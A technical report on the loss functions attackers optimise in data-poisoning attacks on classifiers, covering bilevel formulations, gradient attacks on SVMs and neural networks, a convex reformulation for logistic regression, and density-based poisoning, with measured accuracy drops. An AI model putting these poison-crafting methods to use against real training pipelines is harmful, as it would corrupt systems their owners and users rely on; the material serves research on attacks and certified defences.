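# Loss functions for data poisoning attacks: what an attacker optimises against a classifier trained by gradient descent

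## Poisoning, empirical risk and the losses of learner and attacker

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker changes some of the training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model serves the attacker's ends. According to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the earliest cases were in computer security, with an attack on the generation of worm signatures in 2006 and one on spam filters in 2008. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute each verdict. A user who keeps disputing correct verdicts could gradually spoil the model that learns from the feedback.

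The models attacked here are mostly classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training a classifier means minimising a loss, and most poisoning attacks increase some loss.

### What the learner minimises

Suppose a spam filter uses a single feature, a score $x$ for suspicious wording, shifted so that a typical email scores 0. Each email also has a label $y$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for ordinary mail. The filter computes $f(x) = wx$ and predicts spam when the result is positive. The training set has two spam emails, at $x = 2$ and $x = 1$, and two ordinary ones, at $x = -1$ and $x = -2$. Training means finding a good value for the weight $w$.

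The *margin* of an example is $m = y f(x)$. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means the output is further from zero on the correct side. The *0-1 error* is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong, which are those with $m \le 0$ (a margin of zero counts as a mistake).

The owner of the filter cares about errors on future mail, and nobody can compute those during training. The usual substitute is an average over the examples at hand. An *empirical risk minimiser* is a learner that picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on its training data, usually with a penalty on large parameters:

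$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters (just $w$ in the example), $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent searches for this minimum by repeatedly computing the derivative of the average loss with respect to each parameter and moving the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For neural networks, each step usually uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set.

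Gradient descent cannot minimise the 0-1 error. Changing $w$ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes no prediction, so the error stays the same, its derivative is zero and gradient descent does not update $w$. The same holds at every value of $w$ except $w = 0$, where the error jumps and has no derivative. Learners therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a function with usable gradients that replaces the 0-1 error. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, whose form for several classes is called cross-entropy.

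| Loss on one example | Formula | $m = 2$ | $m = 0$ | $m = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 error | 1 if $m \le 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss | $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Logistic loss | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |

With the hinge loss, no penalty and a starting weight of $w = 0$, all four emails have margin 0 and the average loss is 1. An email with a margin below 1 contributes $-yx$ to the derivative, and an email with a larger margin contributes nothing. The average derivative is therefore $-1.5$. With a step size of 0.5, the first step raises $w$ to 0.75 and lowers the average loss to 0.125. Now only the two emails at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ have margins below 1, so the average derivative is $-0.5$. The second step raises $w$ to 1 and lowers the loss to zero.

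A surrogate is useful both for its gradients and because it can bound the 0-1 error. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, so a low average hinge loss forces the error to be low. After the first step above, the average of 0.125 rules out any mistake, because one wrong email in four would make the average at least 0.25. The logistic loss also bounds the 0-1 error from above once it is divided by $\log 2$ (with natural logarithms it is only 0.69 at margin 0).

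Both surrogates grow roughly linearly as the margin falls, so one example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can add more loss than many well-classified examples combined, and a poisoner can exploit this.

### What one added email does

Suppose an attacker adds a fifth email to the training set, with a score of $x = -8$ and the label "spam". At $w = 0$ the four original emails contribute $-6$ in total to the derivative of the hinge loss, and the new one contributes $+8$. The sum is positive, so gradient descent now moves the weight below zero. The average hinge loss over the five emails is lowest at $w = -0.125$. At that weight the attacker's email has a margin of exactly 1 and zero loss, while the classifier mislabels all four original emails.

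The attack works only if the system accepts a score of $-8$. If the system rejects scores outside the range from $-2$ to 2, the attacker needs four emails at $x = -2$ labelled "spam", as many as there are honest emails, to make the classifier get all the honest mail wrong. Any statement about a poisoning attack therefore needs to specify the *poisoning budget*, which is the number or share of training examples the attacker may add or change, and the set of examples the system will accept. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, include both in their definition of an optimal attack. They prove that linear classifiers can withstand poisoning without any defence if the two classes are far apart with little spread and the set of acceptable examples is small.

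### Two losses in one problem

The attacker has to choose data while anticipating how the learner will respond to it. Mathematicians call this a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem whose constraint is itself an optimisation. For an attacker who adds a set of examples $D_p$ to a clean training set $D$ of size $n$, it reads:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |D_p| \le \varepsilon n} \; A\big(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

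$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D \cup D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D \cup D_p} \ell\big(y f_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first line is the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses poisoned examples to optimise the *attack objective* $A$. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of acceptable examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget as a share of the clean data. The second line is the inner problem, which is ordinary training on data that include the poison. $D_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean data the attacker uses to measure the damage, which may be the original training set or a separate one.

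The inner loss $\ell$ and the outer loss $A$ need not be the same function. In the spam example, the inner hinge loss over five emails reaches its minimum of 0.95 at the poisoned weight of $-0.125$. On the four clean emails, that weight gives an outer objective of about 1.19 if $A$ is the hinge loss and 100% if $A$ is the error rate.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, separate the learner's objective from the attacker's goal, which they express as an "attacker risk function". In their experiments on SVMs and logistic regression, this function was the distance between the learned weights and weights picked in advance, plus a penalty for altering the data too much. Muñoz-González and colleagues also use different symbols for the learner's objective and the attacker's loss, but they choose a familiar function for the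 attacker's loss. They cite the hinge loss for attacks on SVMs and use the multiclass logistic loss in their own experiments. Similarly, for regression, where models predict numbers instead of classes, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) starts from a general attack objective and then sets it to the mean squared error, because most regression models minimise that.

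The inner and outer objectives can differ even when they use the same loss function. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses the logistic loss at both levels, but the attacker evaluates it on clean training data only. The penalty on large parameters appears only in the inner objective, because it is part of the defender's training procedure and has no bearing on the attacker's success. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the inner problem minimises empirical risk and the outer problem maximises empirical risk on data from the same distribution.

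Why would an attacker who wants wrong predictions maximise a hinge or logistic loss at all? The answer lies in how most attackers search. Mei and Zhu's procedure takes a gradient step on the data, retrains the model, and repeats. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attack objective with respect to the data is a product:

$$\nabla_{D} A = \nabla_{\theta} A \cdot \frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial D}$$

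The second factor describes how the trained parameters change when the data change, and it is the harder one to compute. But if $A$ counts errors, the first factor is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate for the error count, as the learner did. The learner's own loss is the obvious candidate, although half of its justification no longer applies, because raising an upper bound on the errors does not guarantee more errors.

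An attacker can also optimise its objective without using gradients. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) train with the hinge loss and let the attacker maximise the number of test errors. They encode the changes to the data, every step of gradient descent and the final error count in one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a solver finds the true maximum, it gives both the worst attack and a certificate, a proven limit on the damage of any attack within the budget. This requires a great deal of computation, and the exact results cover only small linear models.

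A surrogate loss can also cause problems for the attacker that it doesn't cause for the learner. The learner minimises cross-entropy, which can't fall below zero, but the attacker maximises it, and because it has no upper bound, the gradients can explode. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) describes an alternative attacker's loss for image classifiers, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The attacker minimises the cross-entropy with respect to all the labels other than the correct one, while the classifier still minimises ordinary cross-entropy.

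The inner problem may not have a unique solution $\hat\theta$. For logistic regression with a squared penalty the solution is unique, as Costa and colleagues show, and the attacker can replace the inner problem with the equation that sets the gradient of the training loss to zero. Training a neural network can produce many different parameters, depending on the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Sosnin and colleagues fix both, so their guarantees hold for one particular training run.

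### What the attacker may do, know and want

Under the broadest assumption, the attacker can insert or substitute whole examples, including their features and labels. Narrower assumptions restrict what the attacker can change. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the features slightly and leaves the labels correct, which matters when people check the labels by hand. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts the training data on its way to the server and can change only some of the labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also divides attacks into those on labels, on inputs and on both. Costa and colleagues study a mixed case in which the labels of the added examples are fixed beforehand and the attacker chooses their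 features, each between 0 and 1.

These restrictions affect the mathematics as well as the realism of an attack. The attacker can usually follow a gradient to change features, because most are continuous. Labels are discrete, and finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. Budgets also differ greatly. Cinà and colleagues note that clean-label attacks meant to ruin a neural network's overall accuracy assume control over a large fraction of the training set, which they consider a very demanding setting. The budget of an attack that alters every image slightly can't be compared directly with that of an attack that adds 3% new examples.

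NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, the model and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing beyond what they can learn by querying the system. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker who lacks the real training data can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, compute the poison against that model and hope that it also works on the real one. Most research on attack objectives assumes a white-box attacker. This is seldom realistic, but it rules out lack of knowledge as the reason an attack fails. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that perfect knowledge also reveals the upper limit of the damage, but this holds only if the attacker optimises the right quantity and finds its maximum.

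The attacker specifies the goal by choosing the examples on which $A$ measures success. If these represent all future inputs, the attack is indiscriminate and aims to lower overall accuracy. If they come from one subgroup, such as the emails of a single company, it is a subpopulation attack. A targeted attack may concern a single input, in which case the attacker often adds a term that keeps accuracy high on all other inputs to avoid detection. With several classes, the attacker may also want particular wrong predictions. For this, Muñoz-González and colleagues relabel the clean examples with the desired wrong classes, and the attacker minimises the loss on them. Backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a hidden trigger, also require control over the test inputs.

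From here on, this report mainly covers indiscriminate attacks, which aim to cause general errors. Suya and colleagues concede that targeted and subpopulation attacks may be closer to what real attackers want, but they study indiscriminate attacks because these interfere with the basic statistical properties of learning. The gap between a loss and a count of errors is also easiest to measure for indiscriminate attacks.

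Their own measurements show that the damage also depends heavily on the data set. They ran four leading attacks against linear SVMs with a 3% poisoning budget and recorded the highest error that any of them achieved. That error rose by less than 4 percentage points on two tasks of distinguishing handwritten digits, by about 9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points on the Enron emails. The four attacks do not all optimise the same quantity, yet on any one data set they mostly did about equally well. A fair test of which outer objective does the most damage for a given budget therefore has to hold the data and the learner fixed.

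## Attacks that maximise the hinge or logistic loss

Among the attacks that maximise the learner's own loss, the one on support vector machines came first, and it moved a single training point.

### Moving one point against a support vector machine

In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, added one example to the training set of an SVM. The attacker fixes the label $y_c$ of this example in advance and searches only over its features $x_c$. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set and maximises the total hinge loss on it:

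$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained with the poisoned example included. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that the attacker measures the objective on a separate set because the goal is to cause errors on new data, and an objective measured on the training data would need an extra penalty term.

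To follow the gradient of $L$, the attacker has to know how the trained SVM changes when $x_c$ moves. A trained SVM has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and the kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs (for a linear SVM it is their inner product). Each training example has a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a constant $C$. A large $C$ means that training punishes errors heavily and large parameters lightly. The weight of an example depends on its margin:

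- Examples with a margin above 1 have $\alpha_j = 0$ and no influence on the classifier.
- Examples with a margin below 1 have $\alpha_j = C$.
- Examples with a margin of exactly 1 usually have a weight somewhere in between. These are the margin support vectors, and $S$ denotes the set of them.

At the optimum, every example in $S$ satisfies $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, and the weights satisfy $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j = 0$. Now suppose the attacker moves $x_c$ by a tiny amount and no example changes group. Both conditions must still hold after retraining, so their derivatives with respect to $x_c$ are zero. With $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, this gives

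$$Q_{SS}\frac{\partial \alpha_S}{\partial x_c} + y_S \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c} = 0, \qquad y_S^\top \frac{\partial \alpha_S}{\partial x_c} = 0$$

For each feature of $x_c$, this is a system of linear equations with one unknown per margin support vector and one more for the offset. Its solution describes how the weights and the offset respond to the move. The attacker then adds up the effect on the validation examples:

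$$\nabla L = -\sum_{k:\, m_k < 1} \left( Q_{kS}\frac{\partial \alpha_S}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + y_k \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} \right)$$

The sum leaves out validation examples with margins above 1, because their hinge loss is zero and stays zero under a small change.

The search starts from a copy of a training example from the class under attack, with its label flipped. The attacker computes the gradient, moves the point a small fixed distance along it, updates the SVM, and repeats until the validation loss barely rises. The steps have to be small because the formula holds only while every example stays in its group. The gradient is also proportional to $\alpha_c$, so the search stalls if the point moves so far into the class of its label that its margin exceeds 1 and $\alpha_c$ drops to zero. With a linear kernel, the loss keeps growing as the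 point moves away from the data, so the attacker has to confine the point to a box.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with linear SVMs that separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. They used 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search visibly blended the two classes, for example by straightening the lower stroke of a 7 until the image resembled a 1. Each run began with an ordinary mislabelled image, and the search raised the error well above the level that image caused, so the damage didn't come from the wrong label alone.

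Those runs make the attack look more effective than it typically is, because each was the best of five restarts, according to the 2014 chapter. In a second experiment, which averaged over many random training sets and used no restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4 to 6% of the training data to reach the same 15 to 20% error. The results also varied a lot from run to run, which is unsurprising with 100 training images. The attacker also has to control the label of the poisoned example, which is hard when, for example, the users of a spam filter do the labelling.

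### Why the hinge needs smoothing

The derivation above works only for SVMs. For other learners, attackers differentiate the condition that the gradient of the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at the trained weights $w$. This yields a general formula for the response of the learner:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$$

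The Hessian $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. It measures curvature, or how fast the training gradient changes with the weights. The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so its curvature is zero except at the kink at margin 1, where it has no second derivative. Without a penalty on large weights, the Hessian is therefore zero and has no inverse. If there is a penalty, the formula gives an answer, but that answer leaves out the margin support vectors, which sit exactly on the kink and largely determine the decision boundary.

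The spam filter with a single weight shows how wrong the general formula can be. With the poisoned email at $x_c = -8$, training ended at $w = -0.125$, where that email has a margin of exactly 1. A penalty with $\lambda = 1$ does not change this. If the attacker moves the email slightly, the trained weight changes to keep the margin at 1, so $w = 1/x_c$. The true derivative is therefore $-1/x_c^2$, or about $-0.016$. The general formula gives $+0.1$ if it uses the slope of the hinge just below the kink, and zero if it uses the slope just above. The value of $+0.1$ has the wrong sign and would lead the attacker to push the email further out, although moving it slightly inwards does more harm.

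A smoothed hinge replaces the kink with a narrow bend:

$$h_t(m) = t \log\left(1 + e^{(1-m)/t}\right)$$

The constant $t$ sets the width of the bend. The smoothed loss is never more than $t \log 2$ above the hinge, and it approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. Its second derivative peaks at $1/(4t)$ when the margin is 1, so examples near the kink now contribute the curvature that was missing. In the spam example, the general formula gives $-0.0152$ with $t = 0.01$, and $-0.0156$ with $t = 0.001$, which agrees with the true value to four decimal places. The attacker needs the smoothed loss only to compute the derivative, so the victim can still train with the ordinary hinge. But when $t$ is very small, the curvature is concentrated in such a thin band of margins that the derivative is reliable only for tiny moves of the poisoned point.

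With $t = 1$, the smoothed hinge becomes the logistic loss shifted by one unit of margin. Attackers of logistic regression do not face this problem because the logistic loss is curved at every margin.

### Log-loss, several classes and neural networks

In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues extended gradient-based poisoning to classifiers with more than two classes and to neural networks. Such a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its log-loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled class. With several classes, an attacker may want mistakes of any kind or particular mistakes, so there are two objectives:

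$$A_{\text{generic}} = L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w), \qquad A_{\text{specific}} = -L(D'_{\text{val}}, \hat w)$$

An *error-generic* attack maximises the loss on correctly labelled validation data. An *error-specific* attack minimises the loss on $D'_{\text{val}}$, which holds the same inputs relabelled with the classes the attacker wants. Its objective has a minus sign because the loss is minimised. An attacker who wants the rest of the system to keep working can leave some labels correct.

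Both objectives need the derivative of the trained parameters. The general formula for it is impractical for neural networks because it requires inverting the Hessian, which takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$ for a model with $p$ parameters. Approximate methods avoid the inversion, but they still assume that training has reached its minimum almost exactly, and training a network usually stops earlier.

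Muñoz-González and colleagues instead used back-gradient optimisation, a technique from the automatic tuning of training settings. It treats training as what it is in practice, a fixed number $T$ of gradient steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker first runs these steps forwards with the poisoned example in the data. Then the attacker goes through them in reverse order and updates two vectors. One is $v$, which starts as the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters $w_T$. The other is $g$, which starts at zero. At each step,

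$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\, \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)\, v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\, \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}(w_t)\, v$$

The vector $v$ describes how a small change in the parameters at step $t$ would alter the final validation loss. The vector $g$ adds up the influence of the poisoned features over all the steps, and its final value is the gradient the attacker wants. Neither update requires the full Hessian, because the attacker can estimate the product of the Hessian and a vector from the difference between two ordinary gradients.

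The reverse pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation recomputes them by running the training steps backwards from $w_T$. Computation time grows in proportion to $T$, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps, fewer than full training takes.

The first experiments used small binary tasks, including Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, each encoded as the presence or absence of 54 words. With 100 training emails and poison making up 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers, one of them logistic regression, and to 25% for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units.

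Against logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of all ten MNIST digits, an error-generic attack almost doubled the error rate with less than 6% poison. Mislabelling the same number of images at random did much less damage. In the error-specific attack, the attacker's goal was to have 8s classified as 3s, so the attacker's validation set contained only 8s labelled as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model classified them as 3s. The other digits were barely affected.

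Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a larger network, a convolutional one with more than 450,000 parameters, but adding 10 poisoned images to its 1,000 training images did not significantly raise its error. In the same setting, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, whereas random mislabelling raised it to 2.1%. They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, but one trial with 1% poison and three classes of digit can't show that. Later attacks on larger networks have used other ways to compute or approximate the gradient.

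### Logistic regression as a single optimisation problem

All of these attacks climb to a local maximum, so when one does little damage, it is unclear whether the learner is robust or the search got stuck. Costa and colleagues addressed this in 2026 for their attack on logistic regression, in which the attacker chooses only the features of the poisoned examples. They rewrote the bilevel problem so that a solver can compute an upper bound on the loss on the clean training data.

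The first step replaces the inner problem with the condition that the gradient of the training objective is zero, which has a single solution because of the penalty. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and with losses summed instead of averaged, the condition is

$$2\lambda w = \sum_{i} y_i\, p_i\, x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m_i}}$$

The sum runs over clean and poisoned examples. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class for example $i$, so badly classified examples affect the weights most. There is now only one optimisation problem, but it is difficult because the formula for $p_i$ is not convex and the poison's features, which the attacker chooses, are multiplied by other unknowns.

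The second step removes the formula for $p_i$. Costa and colleagues treat each $p_i$ as a free variable between 0 and 1. They then need a constraint that forces it back to the right value, and they get one from an inequality in convex analysis. Let $\ell$ be the logistic loss and let $\ell^*(p) = p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. For any margin and any $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell(m) + \ell^*(p) + p\,m \ge 0$$

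and the left side is zero only if $p = 1/(1+e^m)$. To use this, they take the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with $w$, which gives $\sum_i p_i m_i = 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The sum of the left sides over all examples is then free of products, and they require it to be at most zero:

$$\sum_i \big[\ell(m_i) + \ell^*(p_i)\big] + 2\lambda\lVert w \rVert^2 \le 0$$

Each term in the original sum is at least zero, so if the total is at most zero, every term must be zero. One convex inequality is therefore enough to fix all the $p_i$ at their correct values.

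In the third step they turn the objective into a concave function, which is the kind a solver can maximise reliably. The clean loss is convex in the weights, so maximising it directly is hard. But when all the terms above vanish, the same identities give

$$\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell(m_i) = -\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell^*(p_i) - 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 - \sum_{k \in \text{poison}} \big[\ell(m_k) + \ell^*(p_k)\big]$$

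and every term on the right is concave.

The fourth step deals with the products. For each poisoned example, Costa and colleagues define a new variable $h_k = p_k x_k$, which makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The requirement that the features lie between 0 and 1 becomes $0 \le h_k \le p_k$, also linear. The only constraint left that is not convex is

$$p_k m_k = y_k\, w^\top h_k$$

for each poisoned example, with products of two unknowns on both sides.

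Finally, a solver can handle such products by *branch and bound*. It divides the possible values of the variables into boxes, replaces each product with linear bounds that hold inside a box, and solves the easier problem to get an upper bound on the attacker's objective there. It discards any box whose upper bound is below the value of the best attack found so far and divides the others further. This works only if every variable has a finite range. Costa and colleagues derive the ranges from the penalty, since very large weights would increase the penalty by more than they could reduce the learner's loss.

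The result is an exact restatement of the original attack, but finding an attack does not require most of it. To measure damage, Costa and colleagues used only the first step and a local solver. They started the solver from five random points and kept the attack with the highest clean loss.

### More loss on Spambase, but hardly more errors

Their tests covered eight data sets. They trained on 30% of each, tested on the rest, and repeated this for five random partitions. The poison amounted to 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the clean training set, with labels alternating between the two classes. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

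| Data set | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Stock index direction | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Forensic glass | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Banknotes | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

On the stock index, the clean model is right only 51% of the time, so it has almost no accuracy to lose. On the other data sets, the damage varies widely for the same budget. At 5% poison, the attack lowers the biopsy classifier's accuracy by about one point and the spam filter's by 26. Costa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as how far the clean examples lie from the decision boundary, but did not test them.

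On Spambase, increasing the poison from 5% to 20% raises the average value of the attacker's objective by roughly 10%, from about 908 to 998. But the loss of accuracy rises only from 26.0 to 26.7 points, which is less than the variation between partitions. As Costa and colleagues point out, predicted probabilities can change without changing any predicted class, and the attacker's objective is computed on training data, while accuracy is measured on test data.

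Accuracy does not show all of the change. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the predicted classes correlate with the true ones and is 0 when there is no relation. On Spambase it fell by 0.67 at 5% poison and by 0.75 at 10%, where it was close to zero. The filter still had some predictive value at 5%, the smallest budget, but the next 5% of poison removed most of it. Beyond 10%, the attacker's objective kept rising even though the filter was already nearly useless.

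Little in earlier work suggested this. Biggio et al. and Muñoz-González et al. each plotted their loss beside the error rate for small synthetic data sets with two features, and judged the loss to be a good approximation of the error rate. Their plots show the effect of moving a single poisoned point, whereas on Spambase the attacker adds up to 276.

These measurements are for a version of the attack in which the attacker can't choose the labels. Letting the attacker choose them could only raise the maximum. But the experiments also let some whole-number features take any value, which gives the attacker options that no real example would have.

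### How far the solver got

Costa and colleagues ran the open-source solver SCIP for up to an hour on each problem to find out how close the attacks were to optimal. The 128 runs covered one partition of each data set, all four budgets, and two formulations with two sets of variable ranges each. SCIP did not certify an optimal attack in any of them.

On Spambase with 5% poison, the best attack the solver found had a clean loss of 913, and the solver proved that no attack could exceed 967, a gap of 6%. With 20% poison, the figures were 999 and 1,122, a gap of about 12%. On other data sets, with the full reformulation, the gaps ranged from 4% on the stock index to 78% on the biopsies, so the true maximum loss on the biopsies could be well above the highest the solver found.

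The reformulation helped mainly with these limits. Costa and colleagues also derive a limit by hand, which takes no solver time. SCIP never improved on this limit with the simpler version from the first step, but it did in every case with the full reformulation, reducing the gap by a factor of up to 4.35. The full reformulation was no better at finding attacks, and on Spambase the best ones came from the simpler version. The main obstacle is that the variables $p_k$ for the poisoned examples could still take almost any value between 0 and 1, even after extra calculations had considerably narrowed the possible ranges for the clean examples.

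Even if the gap were closed, the certificate would apply to the logistic loss on clean training data. It would not directly limit the number of test errors, and the Spambase results suggest that the loss and the number of test errors can behave quite differently.

### Poisoning without the bilevel problem

In 2021 Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, in *The Hammer and the Nut*, had already asked whether an attacker of linear classifiers needs the bilevel problem at all. Their alternative drops the learner from the objective. The attacker picks a class $y_t$ to attack and places examples with a different label where examples of that class are most common:

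$$\max_{x_p} \; P(x_p \mid y_t), \qquad P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

$D_t$ contains the attacker's own examples of class $y_t$, and $h$ is the average distance between them. The sum is large when $x_p$ is close to many of these examples, so it estimates their density. The poison ends up looking like a typical member of one class but has the label of another, so no straight boundary can classify all the training data correctly.

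Cinà and colleagues speed up the search by building each poisoned example as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples of the class and optimising only the weights. In their tests, 15 weights were enough for MNIST images with 784 pixels, and 30 were enough for colour photographs with 3,072 values. The attacker never trains a model and needs only data similar to the victim's training set, not the set itself or the victim's parameters.

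In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues show that the validation loss, which is the bilevel objective, is highest when the poisoned point lies at the edge of the permitted area. Their method puts the point far from there.

They compared the two approaches on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The baseline was the 2012 attack for SVMs and a later version of it for logistic regression. The times below are for computing enough poison to make up 20% of the training data. The ranges cover two pairs of classes and two penalty strengths.

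| Learner and data | Bilevel attack | Density attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST | 123 to 168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 261 to 460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SVM, CIFAR-10 | 40 to 116 seconds | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 to 4.9 hours | 7 to 9 seconds |

Cinà and colleagues plot test accuracy and describe their results as comparable to those of the bilevel attacks, or better when the victim uses a weak penalty. The density attack also worked on SVMs with three classes, to which the 2012 attack does not apply.

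Surprisingly, an attack that ignores the victim's loss does about as well as one that maximises it. The bilevel attacks may have got stuck at poor local maxima, which is plausible because they place their points one at a time. Or they may have reached a higher loss without causing more errors, as on Spambase. Cinà and colleagues compare accuracy and running time but not the loss each attack achieved, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

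## Why the highest loss need not mean the most errors

An attack can reach a higher loss than its rivals without causing more errors, even if the search finds the true maximum. The hinge and logistic losses put an upper bound on the number of errors, which is useful to someone who wants few errors but gives an attacker almost no guarantee of causing many.

### The bound works in one direction

The logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, like the hinge loss, is never smaller than the 0-1 error. An attacker who raises the average of either loss to 5 knows only that at least one example is misclassified, because a correctly classified example has a loss below 1.

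Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe calibrated losses. Pushing a calibrated loss towards its minimum at each input also pushes the 0-1 error towards its minimum. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses this property to turn a limit on the surrogate loss into a limit on the error rate. These results apply to a learner minimising a loss and have no counterpart for an attacker who maximises the hinge loss, which has no maximum.

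### One input and several classes

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, make this argument about attacks on test inputs. In these attacks the model is already trained, and the attacker changes one input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker usually maximises the cross-entropy on the changed input. Robey and colleagues compare two outputs that such a change might produce. Each is a list of probabilities for $K$ classes, and the first class is the correct one:

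$$z_A = \left(\tfrac{1}{K}+\epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K}-\epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K},\dots,\tfrac{1}{K}\right), \qquad z_B = \left(0.5-\epsilon,\; 0.5+\epsilon,\; 0,\dots,0\right)$$

The model narrowly picks the first class with $z_A$ and picks the second with $z_B$. For ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 in $z_A$ and 0.49 in $z_B$, so the cross-entropy is 2.21 for $z_A$ and 0.71 for $z_B$. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses $z_A$ and causes no error. The example needs at least three classes, because with two, $z_B$ has the higher loss.

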